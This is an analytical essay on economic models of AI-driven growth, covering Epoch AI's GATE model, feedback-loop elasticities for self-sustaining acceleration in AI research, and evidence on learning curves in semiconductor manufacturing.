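When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this investment would come before AI produced much of value, because the model's planner anticipates the returns from automating everything later. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gave a larger figure for all AI investment under the default settings, $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. World output would grow by 23%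 in 2027, about as much as it normally grows in seven years.

Actual US spending on AI compute in 2025 was less than 1% of GATE's figure for that year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly 0.7% of world output. That total leaves out other companies and countries, but GATE's figure for 2025 is still about 34 times as large.

The timing also differs, because GATE's planner raises investment to a very high level in the first year, while real spending has climbed quickly from a low base. If the four companies' total kept growing at 84% a year, its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would take nearly six years to reach $25 trillion.

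Potlogea and Ho argue that the gap is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their work might capture much of that value, so developing it even a year sooner could justify enormous spending. They suggest several reasons why investors hold back, including fear of regulation or special taxes, doubts about robotics, and a habit of expecting things to stay normal. They accept that investors may see something GATE gets wrong, and say they can't identify the main cause of the gap.

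The last explanation deserves more weight than they give it. GATE's adjustment costs already look too high to match recent growth, and lowering them would make the planner want even more compute. The excess therefore probably comes from the expected benefits. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute each task needs, and it assumes that software can replace people even in physical work, without the need for robots. A planner with that knowledge should invest heavily, but its choices are weak evidence of what investors without it should do.

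The growth forecast depends on the same investment. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find growth above 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks. This is possible with a CES function because going from 10% to 30% automation raises effective labour by about 89% if digital workers are plentiful and people move freely to the remaining tasks. Output grows by about 24% a year if this takes three years and capital keeps up, but the same change adds only about 3% a year if it takes 20 years. Fast growth in GATE thus requires the planner's vast early spending on compute, which hasn't happened.

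### Adding doubt

With the model's optional uncertainty add-on, the planner doesn't know how much of the economy AI can ever automate. The user lists several possible limits and gives each a probability. The planner makes the choice with the best average result across these cases, and revises the probabilities as AI passes each limit.

In Epoch AI's example, investors initially think there is a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it reaches 100%. When AI passes the halfway point, they rule out the first case. The documentation splits that case's 50% evenly between the other two, giving 55% and 45%. The formula in the technical paper keeps their 3:2 ratio, giving 60% and 40%, which is the standard way to update probabilities.

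Doubt reduces investment because the planner might build chips for automation that never arrives. Potlogea and Ho tested a 50% chance that AI would never get past 30% of tasks, combined with another add-on, the R&D wedge. The wedge makes the planner underestimate what research achieves, much as a company ignores benefits that go to its competitors. Together, the two lowered AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%. The wedge alone barely changed investment, so most of the reduction came from doubt. The remaining 15% is still more than 20 times the four companies' share in 2026.

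A third add-on prevents people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With this restriction, the gain from 30% automation in the earlier calculation is 47% instead of 89%. Potlogea and Ho found that with all three add-ons, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and passed 30% a year around full automation.

In GATE's uncertainty add-on, investors still know how much compute each step requires, and the highest limit they consider is always the true one. They can therefore be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. This means GATE can't simulate companies building data centres for AI that fails to arrive and then cutting spending, which is one of the main risks for a forecast based on the revenue loop.

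### Objections from both sides

The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted to the 23% growth forecast with disbelief. Potlogea and Ho also call it extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI tells users to treat GATE as a guide to general patterns rather than a precise forecast. Other sceptics object that GATE leaves out the time businesses take to adopt new technology and the market power of AI companies, which might restrict supply to keep prices high.

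Some AI researchers think the model is too conservative. It allows AI to improve its own software very rapidly only if the whole economy also grows at absurd rates. It also holds productivity outside AI constant, so AI can add workers but can't invent a better battery or drug. Including such inventions could make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's calculation would then break down.

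Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticized from both sides, and worry that adding ever more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a desired answer. Their warning about tuning is fair, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel, because adoption delays matter most in the next few years, while inventions by AI would matter most after it had automated a large share of research.

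Golub's main criticism is of how GATE models people and AI working together. The model uses one fixed value of ρ for the whole economy and all future years. But AI that starts as an assistant to experienced professionals might later manage or replace them, and Golub thinks this could change many of the model's conclusions.

### One planner and no prices

Golub points out that if markets are sufficiently complete, competing companies arrive at the same plan as a single planner, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. In complete markets, investors can trade claims on every possible future outcome. On this view, the $25 trillion is also what well-informed investors would spend under ideal conditions.

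Actual companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund their spending, while the planner can redirect a quarter of the world's output. Golub notes, however, that companies may invest too much in research when they expect the winner to take most of the market, and that they don't bear all the risks AI creates for others. It is therefore unclear whether AI research gets too little money, which is the assumption behind the R&D wedge. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model to study such distortions.

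GATE has no markets, so it doesn't produce wages, interest rates or chip prices. This makes the model harder to test, since interest rates reflect what investors expect and could reveal a mistake years before output does. It also limits what we can learn from GATE about scarcity. The adjustment cost counts the whole premium for fast expansion as wasted resources, but in a real shortage, part of the premium is profit for chip makers, who can spend it on new factories.

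GATE's hardware also doesn't get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Earlier purchases do make later ones less expensive, because the adjustment cost depends on purchases relative to the existing stock. In the illustrative version of the formula, adding one unit costs 2.33 when the stock is 1 and 1.58 when the stock is 2. However, this effect can never bring the cost below list price, and only research spending lowers the list price, so the learning loop that MTAIR called for is still missing.

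## The case for measuring how strong the loops are

GATE needs 800 numbers to describe one plan for the world economy. A forecaster may only want to know whether AI progress could keep speeding up through its own feedback, which depends on the combined strength of the loops. Two papers from 2026 show how to calculate that strength from a few elasticities, without simulating any future year.

Both build on a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, technology is a stock, and research adds an improvement to it each year. The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the stock. Suppose technology becomes 1% better. If the yearly improvement also becomes 1% larger, the growth rate stays the same. If the improvement becomes only 0.5% larger, growth slows as technology advances, and if it becomes 1.2% larger, growth speeds up. Whether growth slows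 or speeds up therefore depends on whether the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to the stock is below or above one.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. They keep "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below one, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI that does research adds another way for better technology to speed up improvement. In these models, as in Forethought's, progress can slow even when AI does all the research, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

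### Software and hardware research together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research sectors. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, some of whom design chips. Better chips also run more AI researchers, some of whom work on algorithms. Higher output also pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

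With several stocks, the modeller needs an elasticity for every pair. Here is an invented example with two:

| A 1% rise in this stock | raises yearly software improvement by | raises yearly hardware improvement by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Hardware | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Neither sector can accelerate alone, since each has an elasticity of only 0.5 with respect to its own stock. We can find their combined strength by starting with a 1% rise in software and repeatedly feeding the results back through the table. The first pass gives 0.5% for software and 0.9% for hardware. The next three give 0.61% and 0.90%, then 0.67% and 1.00%, then 0.73% and 1.10%. By the fourth pass, the hardware figure is one and a half times the software figure, and every further pass multiplies both by 1.1.

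That multiplier is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, or matrix. It measures the strength of the whole network once the effects have settled into fixed proportions. The passes are steps in a calculation, not years. If software is 2% better and hardware 3% better, their yearly improvements are 2.2% and 3.3% larger, so both growth rates rise. An eigenvalue above one therefore means acceleration, just as an elasticity above one does for a single stock. If the effect of software on hardware were 0.4 instead of 0.9, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

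Forethought used judgement to estimate the odds that the software, chip technology and chip production loops would each accelerate alone. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only qualitative reasons for these odds, and refers to forthcoming mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four people behind the network model. The eigenvalue can be used to calculate the combined effect of loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone.

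### Thirteen per cent of tasks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their research, that the calibration needs three kinds of input: the share of income that goes to labour, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Automation strengthens the loops because compute does work that people used to do, and an economy can add compute much more easily than people.

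| Tasks that AI has automated | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | steady growth doubles |
| 13% in every sector | growth becomes explosive |
| all software research and 5% elsewhere | output becomes infinite within six years |

Automating the first 8% of tasks doubles growth, and automating the next 5% removes any limit on it, so the effect is far from proportional. The worked example for acyclic models would behave similarly as its loop strength approached 1.

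Hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other sectors. As a result, automating a task there contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. If this is right, a measure of AI's effect on GDP could miss most of the feedback, since AI might do very little ordinary work while making chip research much more productive.

The 13% threshold should not be read as a forecast. GATE assumes that AI could already do 10% of all tasks at the start of 2025. In the network model, growth should have more than doubled if companies everywhere had handed those tasks over, and nothing like that has happened. Slow adoption may be part of the explanation, but the threshold also assumes that scarce human work never holds output back much. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and call their result "a statement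 about possibility". They add that an economy barely past the threshold could take many decades for output to become infinite.

### Graphs that contain cycles

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as directed graphs, as MTAIR did, but theirs contain cycles. Ordinary arrows show how quantities affect each other at a given moment, and triangles show yearly flows adding to their stocks. For example, algorithms affect capability, capability affects the yearly improvement in algorithms, and a triangle leads from that improvement back to algorithms.

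Without the triangles, the graphs have no cycles, so the modeller can multiply the elasticities along each path from a stock to its own yearly change, then add the products. Separating stocks from flows avoids cycles just as the one-year lag does in a time-sliced model, but without requiring a copy of every quantity for every year.

When revenue from AI also funds its inputs, there are several stocks and the condition again involves an eigenvalue. It reduces to requiring that three terms sum to more than one. In these terms, e(X→Z) is the elasticity of Z with respect to X. A is algorithmic efficiency, I is its yearly improvement, C is capability, Y is output, T is training compute and D is data. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and K is the inference compute used to run AI systems that do research.

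core loop = e(C→I) × e(A→C) ÷ [1 − e(A→I)]

loop through training compute and data = e(C→Y) × [e(T→C) + e(D→C)]

loop through experimental and inference compute = e(C→Y) × [e(E→I) + e(K→I)] × e(A→C) ÷ [1 − e(A→I)]

Take invented values in which the self-loop e(A→I) is 0 and the core loop is 0.6. Algorithms and training compute each affect capability with an elasticity of 1, data has no effect, and experimental and inference compute together affect algorithmic improvement with an elasticity of 0.5. The result then depends on how much capability raises output:

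| Term | Elasticity of output 0.1 | Elasticity of output 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Training compute and data | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Experimental and inference compute | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 1.05 |

Acceleration begins when the elasticity of output passes about 0.27. (The sum is a shortcut and differs slightly from the eigenvalue, which is 0.77 in the first case and 1.04 in the second, but both cross one at the same point.)

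The loops still matter to a forecaster when the sum is 0.75. If human research keeps growing, the steady growth rate of capability equals the direct contribution from that research divided by one minus the sum. That is 2.5 times the direct contribution with only the core loop and 4 times with all three terms, so the economic loops make capability grow 60% faster even though the growth rate stays constant. For someone estimating when human-level AI will arrive, this difference could matter as much as whether the sum is above or below the threshold.

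Crossing the threshold may also change little at first. With a sum of 1.05, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise its growth rate by only about 3%. Even if efficiency were already tripling every year, it would take about 21 years to reach infinity in the equations.

The condition assumes that 1% more output pays for 1% more new compute. That is reasonable for one AI company, which can buy chips without changing their price much, but not for the whole industry. If scarcity raises the price by 0.5% for each 1% increase in purchases, 1% more money buys only 0.67% more compute. The sum of the two economic terms then falls from 0.45 to 0.30, and the total falls from 1.05 to 0.90. Adding a learning loop with a strength of 0.2 would raise the total to 1.16 without scarcity, or to 0.95 with it. Both price effects can therefore change the answer, but MTAIR and this condition leave them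 out.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

With real data, Cunningham and colleagues test only the core loop, both for simplicity and because the larger economic loops will be slower. They split it into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of this effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The paper assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so it estimates their effect from the slope between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that slope, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would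 have to triple research effort, which requires about 15% more effort for each point.

The estimate for recent years is about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, their productivity would have risen about tenfold.

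Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same range. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, but even that would give only 14% per point, and more code does not mean proportionally more research. An engineer's gain also overstates the gain in research as a whole, since experiments need compute as well as people.

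The calculation is also less reassuring because the 9% is an average over a period that began when AI might not have helped engineers at all. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The paper says the effect is probably increasing, and that its model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the tripling of algorithmic efficiency for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Ho later estimated a tenfold gain a year across all stages. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scales, which would raise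 the threshold to about 18%.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual reasoning behind such tests, which is that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, returns to research are strong enough for an explosion once better algorithms supply the researchers. An important objection, reflected in the title, is that adding far more researchers at once might produce less than past growth suggests, because some work has to wait for other results.

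### What the companies have not published

AI companies could settle some of this with their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in their laboratories, how their research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI researchers, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. Outsiders have rough estimates of staff and total chips, but few reliable figures for training compute since 2024 and none for spending on inference for research.

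The inference figure could provide a separate check on the 9%. If a company divides its research money efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much research effort would rise if it ran 1% more of them. Better AI also makes each one more productive, and the paper derives an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 for this effect from older research on the trade-off between training and inference. Multiplying the exponent by the spending share gives the effect of capability on research effort. Even with an exponent of 0.3, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on inference to reach 15%, and about 30% to reach 9%. The exponent is outdated and companies may spend inefficiently, but these shares seem high for 2025. They may become plausible soon, since OpenAI's latest figures show that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold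 in six months.

Adding the economic loops requires five more elasticities, including the effect of capability on output. The core loop in the paper's calibration is about 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, the same as in the invented example. With the example's 0.5 for experimental and inference compute, each point on the capability index would have to raise output by about 4% to provide the missing 0.4. At that rate, output would have nearly doubled over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

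If output means GDP, that clearly hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues report that one AI company's revenue has grown about threefold a year. If output means that revenue, the economic loops could already be strong enough, provided that better AI caused most of the growth and companies spent the proceeds on compute. Neither is safe to assume, because revenue also grows when more customers discover existing products, and most of the laboratories' money still comes from outside investors. Setting the economic loops aside because they are slow is therefore better justified for GDP than for revenue.

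### Elasticities that change

An elasticity describes the effect of a small change from present conditions, so it may not hold over the very large changes in a forecast of accelerating growth. Davidson's CES formula shows how far the elasticity can fall when AI has automated half of all research tasks and ρ is −0.5, his best guess. When AI does as much work per task as people do, 1% more AI work raises research by 0.5%. When it does 10 times as much, the same increase raises research by 0.24%, and at 1,000 times by only 0.03%, so a loop that passed the test at the start would soon fail it.

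The 13% threshold doesn't include this decline because it is based on a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the elasticity stays at 0.5 however much work AI does. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the example, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% at the 1,000-fold level would bring the elasticity back to about 0.46, because people could concentrate on the few remaining tasks. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on how fast automation spreads, which a single measurement of today's elasticities can't show.

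Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, and they don't assume constant elasticities. If training has two 50-hour steps and AI can speed up only the second, making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 more hours. This produces a growth spurt that ends unless AI learns to improve the first step.

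METR found some evidence of such limits when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human work kept producing improvements. The experiment covered one optimisation problem, and the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how later systems will perform.

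Another limit concerns how different kinds of progress combine. The three-part condition adds its terms, so a strong loop can compensate for a weak one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a stricter condition for software progress with a fixed number of chips. Capability here is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by people hold back the rest. Each must therefore have a return above one, and the smaller return determines the outcome.

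Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations with varied inputs. That share is zero when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth and 85% when it is in the fastest fifth, so better data on algorithms would settle more of this disagreement than better data on how many tasks AI can do. These estimates still assume constant elasticities. They also hold hardware fixed, on the grounds that it would respond too slowly, so they leave out the feedback from revenue and chip prices.

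Even an elasticity that always stays above one need not produce an explosion in the mathematical sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a technology whose yearly improvement is proportional to A × log A instead of a fixed power of A. The elasticity is 1 + 1 ÷ log A, using natural logarithms, so it falls from 1.43 when A is 10 to 1.07 when A is a million, but never reaches one. Growth keeps accelerating, faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite. Data from a short period could fit this curve and a true explosion about equally well.

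Ord also shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed delay this can't happen, however large each improvement is. Software developers might shorten their cycle a great deal, but the loops through hardware are limited by how long construction takes. Those loops can still accelerate for a long time, but the threshold test doesn't show how quickly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that we also can't use a fixed equation of this kind to estimate how uncertain the date of an explosion is, or how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

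## Does producing more chips make them cheaper?

The worked examples use an invented strength of 0.2 for the learning loop. The real strength is hard to measure because chips get cheaper for at least three reasons: economies of scale, learning, and research into better designs and manufacturing methods. All three produce much the same falling price curve, and much of the research would have happened however many chips AI companies bought.

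Only the part of the fall in compute prices that depends on purchases belongs in the feedback loop. Suppose AI companies double their orders and the price of compute falls by 30% over the next year. If research alone would have cut the price by 25%, the extra orders made it only about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been (0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 0.93).

### Design costs and factories

A company pays for a chip design once, so the design cost per chip falls as it sells more chips. If the design costs $500 million, that is $500 per chip when the company sells one million and $100 when it sells five million, a saving of $400. Another fivefold increase saves only $80 more. These savings are large for a cheap phone chip, but Epoch AI puts the price of NVIDIA's H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and $400 is 1.5% of that. Scale matters more to a company that wants its own chip and needs only 50,000 of them, since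 the same design would then cost $10,000 per chip.

Factories are a much larger fixed cost. Suppose one costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 600,000 wafers a year. (A wafer is the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips.) The factory adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer if it is full, and $13,300 if it is half full. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a finished wafer from TSMC's 3-nanometre process sells for about $20,000. According to Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, chip factories lose money when they run below 75–80% of capacity.

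Leading-edge chip factories have become more expensive because each generation of chips needs more processing steps and costlier machines. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. Few companies sell enough chips to use such a factory's full capacity, so production has become concentrated. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and plans $52–56 billion of capital spending in 2026. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip.

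Extra demand lowers the factory cost per wafer only while there is spare capacity. TSMC's advanced factories were already busy in 2024 and 2025, so more AI orders required new factories, each with its own fixed cost. Economies of scale can therefore explain why the industry has so few manufacturers, but they don't imply that the next doubling of AI demand will make chips much cheaper.

### Learning and yields

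Wright's law describes learning with a simple formula:

cost = initial cost × (cumulative production ÷ initial cumulative production)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The learning rate is the fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. If b is 0.2, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so the learning rate is 13%. A tenfold increase in cumulative production cuts the cost by 37%. The exponent b is an elasticity, so 1% more cumulative production lowers the cost by about 0.2%. The loop strength of 0.2 in the worked examples therefore assumes that the learning rate is 13% and that buyers receive the whole saving.

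In chip making, learning mostly raises yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's early production can be faulty, and that experience can bring this below 10%. Engineers test the chips from each production run, trace the faults, and adjust the process before the next one. IBM engineers regularly compared the causes of faulty memory chips at plants in Germany and the United States, so an improvement at one plant quickly reached the other.

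Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 chips. At a 10% yield, six chips work and each costs about $3,300, while at a 90% yield, 54 work and each costs about $370. A perfect yield would cut the cost by only another 10%, so most of this kind of learning comes early in a product's life. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of memory chips, also finds more learning at the start of the life cycle, but less learning overall once it accounts for firms that make several products at once.

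### Seven generations of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly sales by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data cover seven generations of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory in computers, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. An average of 18 firms made each type of chip, compared with the three that make HBM today.

The firms did not disclose their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a firm with a larger share charges a higher markup:

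marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 measures how strongly buyers respond to price and comes from earlier studies. In this model, a monopolist charges 2.25 times its marginal cost, and a firm with 20% of the market charges 1.125 times. If competitors reduce a firm's share from 100% to 20%, the price halves even if no firm has learned to make chips at lower cost. Studies that only compare prices with cumulative production would attribute that drop to learning.

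Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20%, which means b is about 0.32. Firms learned over three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one made by a rival, wherever the rival was based. For example, if a firm makes 20 of every 100 chips in the world, the other 80 add as much to its experience as making about 24 more itself, for a total of about 44. A single manufacturer would gain experience from making all 100, so concentration may speed up learning even as it weakens competition.

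Experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. This would seriously limit the learning loop for AI if manufacturers had to learn to make each new chip from scratch, but NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the same TSMC process, so much of what TSMC learned from making Hopper probably helped with Blackwell. The gain is less certain when designers move to a new process or a new generation of memory.

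The 20% figure also depends on how the analysis treats time. When Irwin and Klenow added a steady time trend, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1.3% and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. They also cite an earlier study by Harald Gruber that found no significant learning for DRAM after allowing for time and current production.

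### Why a time trend fits equally well

These estimates are unstable because production usually grows exponentially. If costs fall at a rate m each year for reasons unrelated to production, and cumulative production grows at a rate g, costs will still follow Wright's law exactly, with b equal to m ÷ g. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined this problem using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, solar panels and beer. They fitted several formulas to the data available up to some past year, then compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, but a plain exponential trend in time was almost as good. In nearly every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, as Sahal's explanation requires.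 A formula with both time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

A formula based only on annual production, which captures economies of scale but not learning, did worse over short periods but not much worse overall. Nagy and colleagues conclude that scale and learning probably both matter. They note that large falls in production would have given a better test, but few of their technologies ever had one. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one method overestimates a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

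Lower prices also increase sales, which distorts the estimate further. Suppose research alone lowers the cost by 0.10 a year in logarithmic units. If sales rise by 1% for each 1% fall in price and would have grown by 0.10 a year anyway, production grows by 0.20 a year. An analyst who compares the fall in cost with the growth in production finds that b is 0.5, a learning rate of 29%, when the true rate is zero. The analyst has mistaken the association produced by the whole feedback loop for the effect of production on cost. This example follows a model by the economist William Nordhaus.

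The two explanations give the same forecast until production growth changes. If AI demand raises growth in this example from 0.20 to 0.40 a year, the forecast fall in costs over five years is 63% using the measured b and 39% using the time trend.

### A test from the Second World War

Separating learning from a time trend requires production that changes for reasons other than cost, and preferably falls as well as rises. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War, which met these conditions. Battlefield needs largely determined orders, which grew enormously and then levelled off or fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, which suggests that cumulative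 production mattered more than the current rate.

They used three datasets. The learning rates below come from converting their estimates of b, and the last column gives the cost decline that remains after subtracting the time trend.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the decline credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 67% |
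| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices for seven branches of the army | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. The 67% deserves less weight than the other two figures in a forecast of chip prices, because it measures only labour, not total cost. A factory that buys more machines needs fewer workers, but it has to pay for the machines. The contract result is fragile, since the effect of experience disappears if the model includes a separate time trend for each branch of the army. Across all three datasets, Lafond and colleagues found almost no separate benefit from a higher monthly rate of production, so the wartime data provide little evidence of large economies of scale.

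This is still the best evidence here that extra demand lowers costs. It has limited relevance to AI chips because wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, while AI chip designs change every year or two. "Experience" in this test could also include research that companies did because they were producing more. As a rough estimate, we could attribute half of Irwin and Klenow's effect to learning, which would lower b from 0.32 to 0.16 and the learning rate from 20% to about 10%.

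### The research behind Moore's law

The remaining time trend takes research effort to sustain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the research, reports that research productivity in semiconductors has fallen by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves every ten years, and the required effort grows 18-fold in a little over 40 years.

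A critic in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it unsurprising that each doubling of chip density takes more research. After 25 doublings, a chip is over 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds far more than the first one did. The critic finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal and then say ideas are harder to find when that growth takes more work. The objection is reasonable as a comment on the paper's title, but it doesn't help someone forecasting compute per dollar, because another doubling still requires more research effort than the last.

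Chip companies fund some chip research from their revenue, so AI demand could lower the price of compute through research as well as through practice in the factory. By Davidson's estimate, compute per dollar doubles five times each time cumulative research doubles. At that rate, raising the growth of cumulative research from 5% to 7% a year would raise the growth of compute per dollar from 28% to 40% a year. However, companies might have to pay more for scarce engineers, and results could take years to reach the market. A model that treats all chip research as exogenous would leave out this effect.

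### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar for AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. The measure is the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, divided by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation.

Compute per dollar improved most after sales growth had slowed, which does not look like an effect of volume. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Compute per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Most of the improvement came from a new design that did more calculation per chip rather than from cheaper production of an old one. Shortages may have hidden some of the savings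 before mid-2024.

A longer comparison also shows no acceleration. NVIDIA's GB300, on sale since 2025, gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100. That is an improvement of 49% a year, the same as the recent average, even though AI chip sales grew enormously in between. Two chips are a small sample, and a higher profit margin on the GB300 could hide a larger fall in production cost.

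The H100 lets us follow a single design. Cumulative spending on it and its close relative, the H200, rose from about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $125 billion by the end of 2025, or about six doublings. (Including sales before 2023 would make it slightly fewer.) With a 20% learning rate, the unit cost should have fallen by about three quarters. Epoch AI estimates that the price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which is a drop of about a fifth after inflation. Either learning was much weaker than in Irwin and Klenow's data or the seller kept most of the saving, and we can't tell which from prices alone.

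### How much experience AI demand adds

How much manufacturers learn from AI purchases depends on how much those purchases add to everything they have already made. Total past production doubles much sooner when it starts small, so the three main components of an AI chip differ a great deal in how quickly they reach the next doubling. Advanced packaging joins the logic chip to its memory, and nearly all leading AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS.

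| Component | World production | Share used by NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025 | Share of component cost in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 2.5 million wafers in 2024, 3.8 million in 2025 | 11–12% | 13–14% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | over 90% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 a year later | over 90% | 15% |

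These are all Epoch AI's estimates or industry figures it collected. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower packaging share of 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity.

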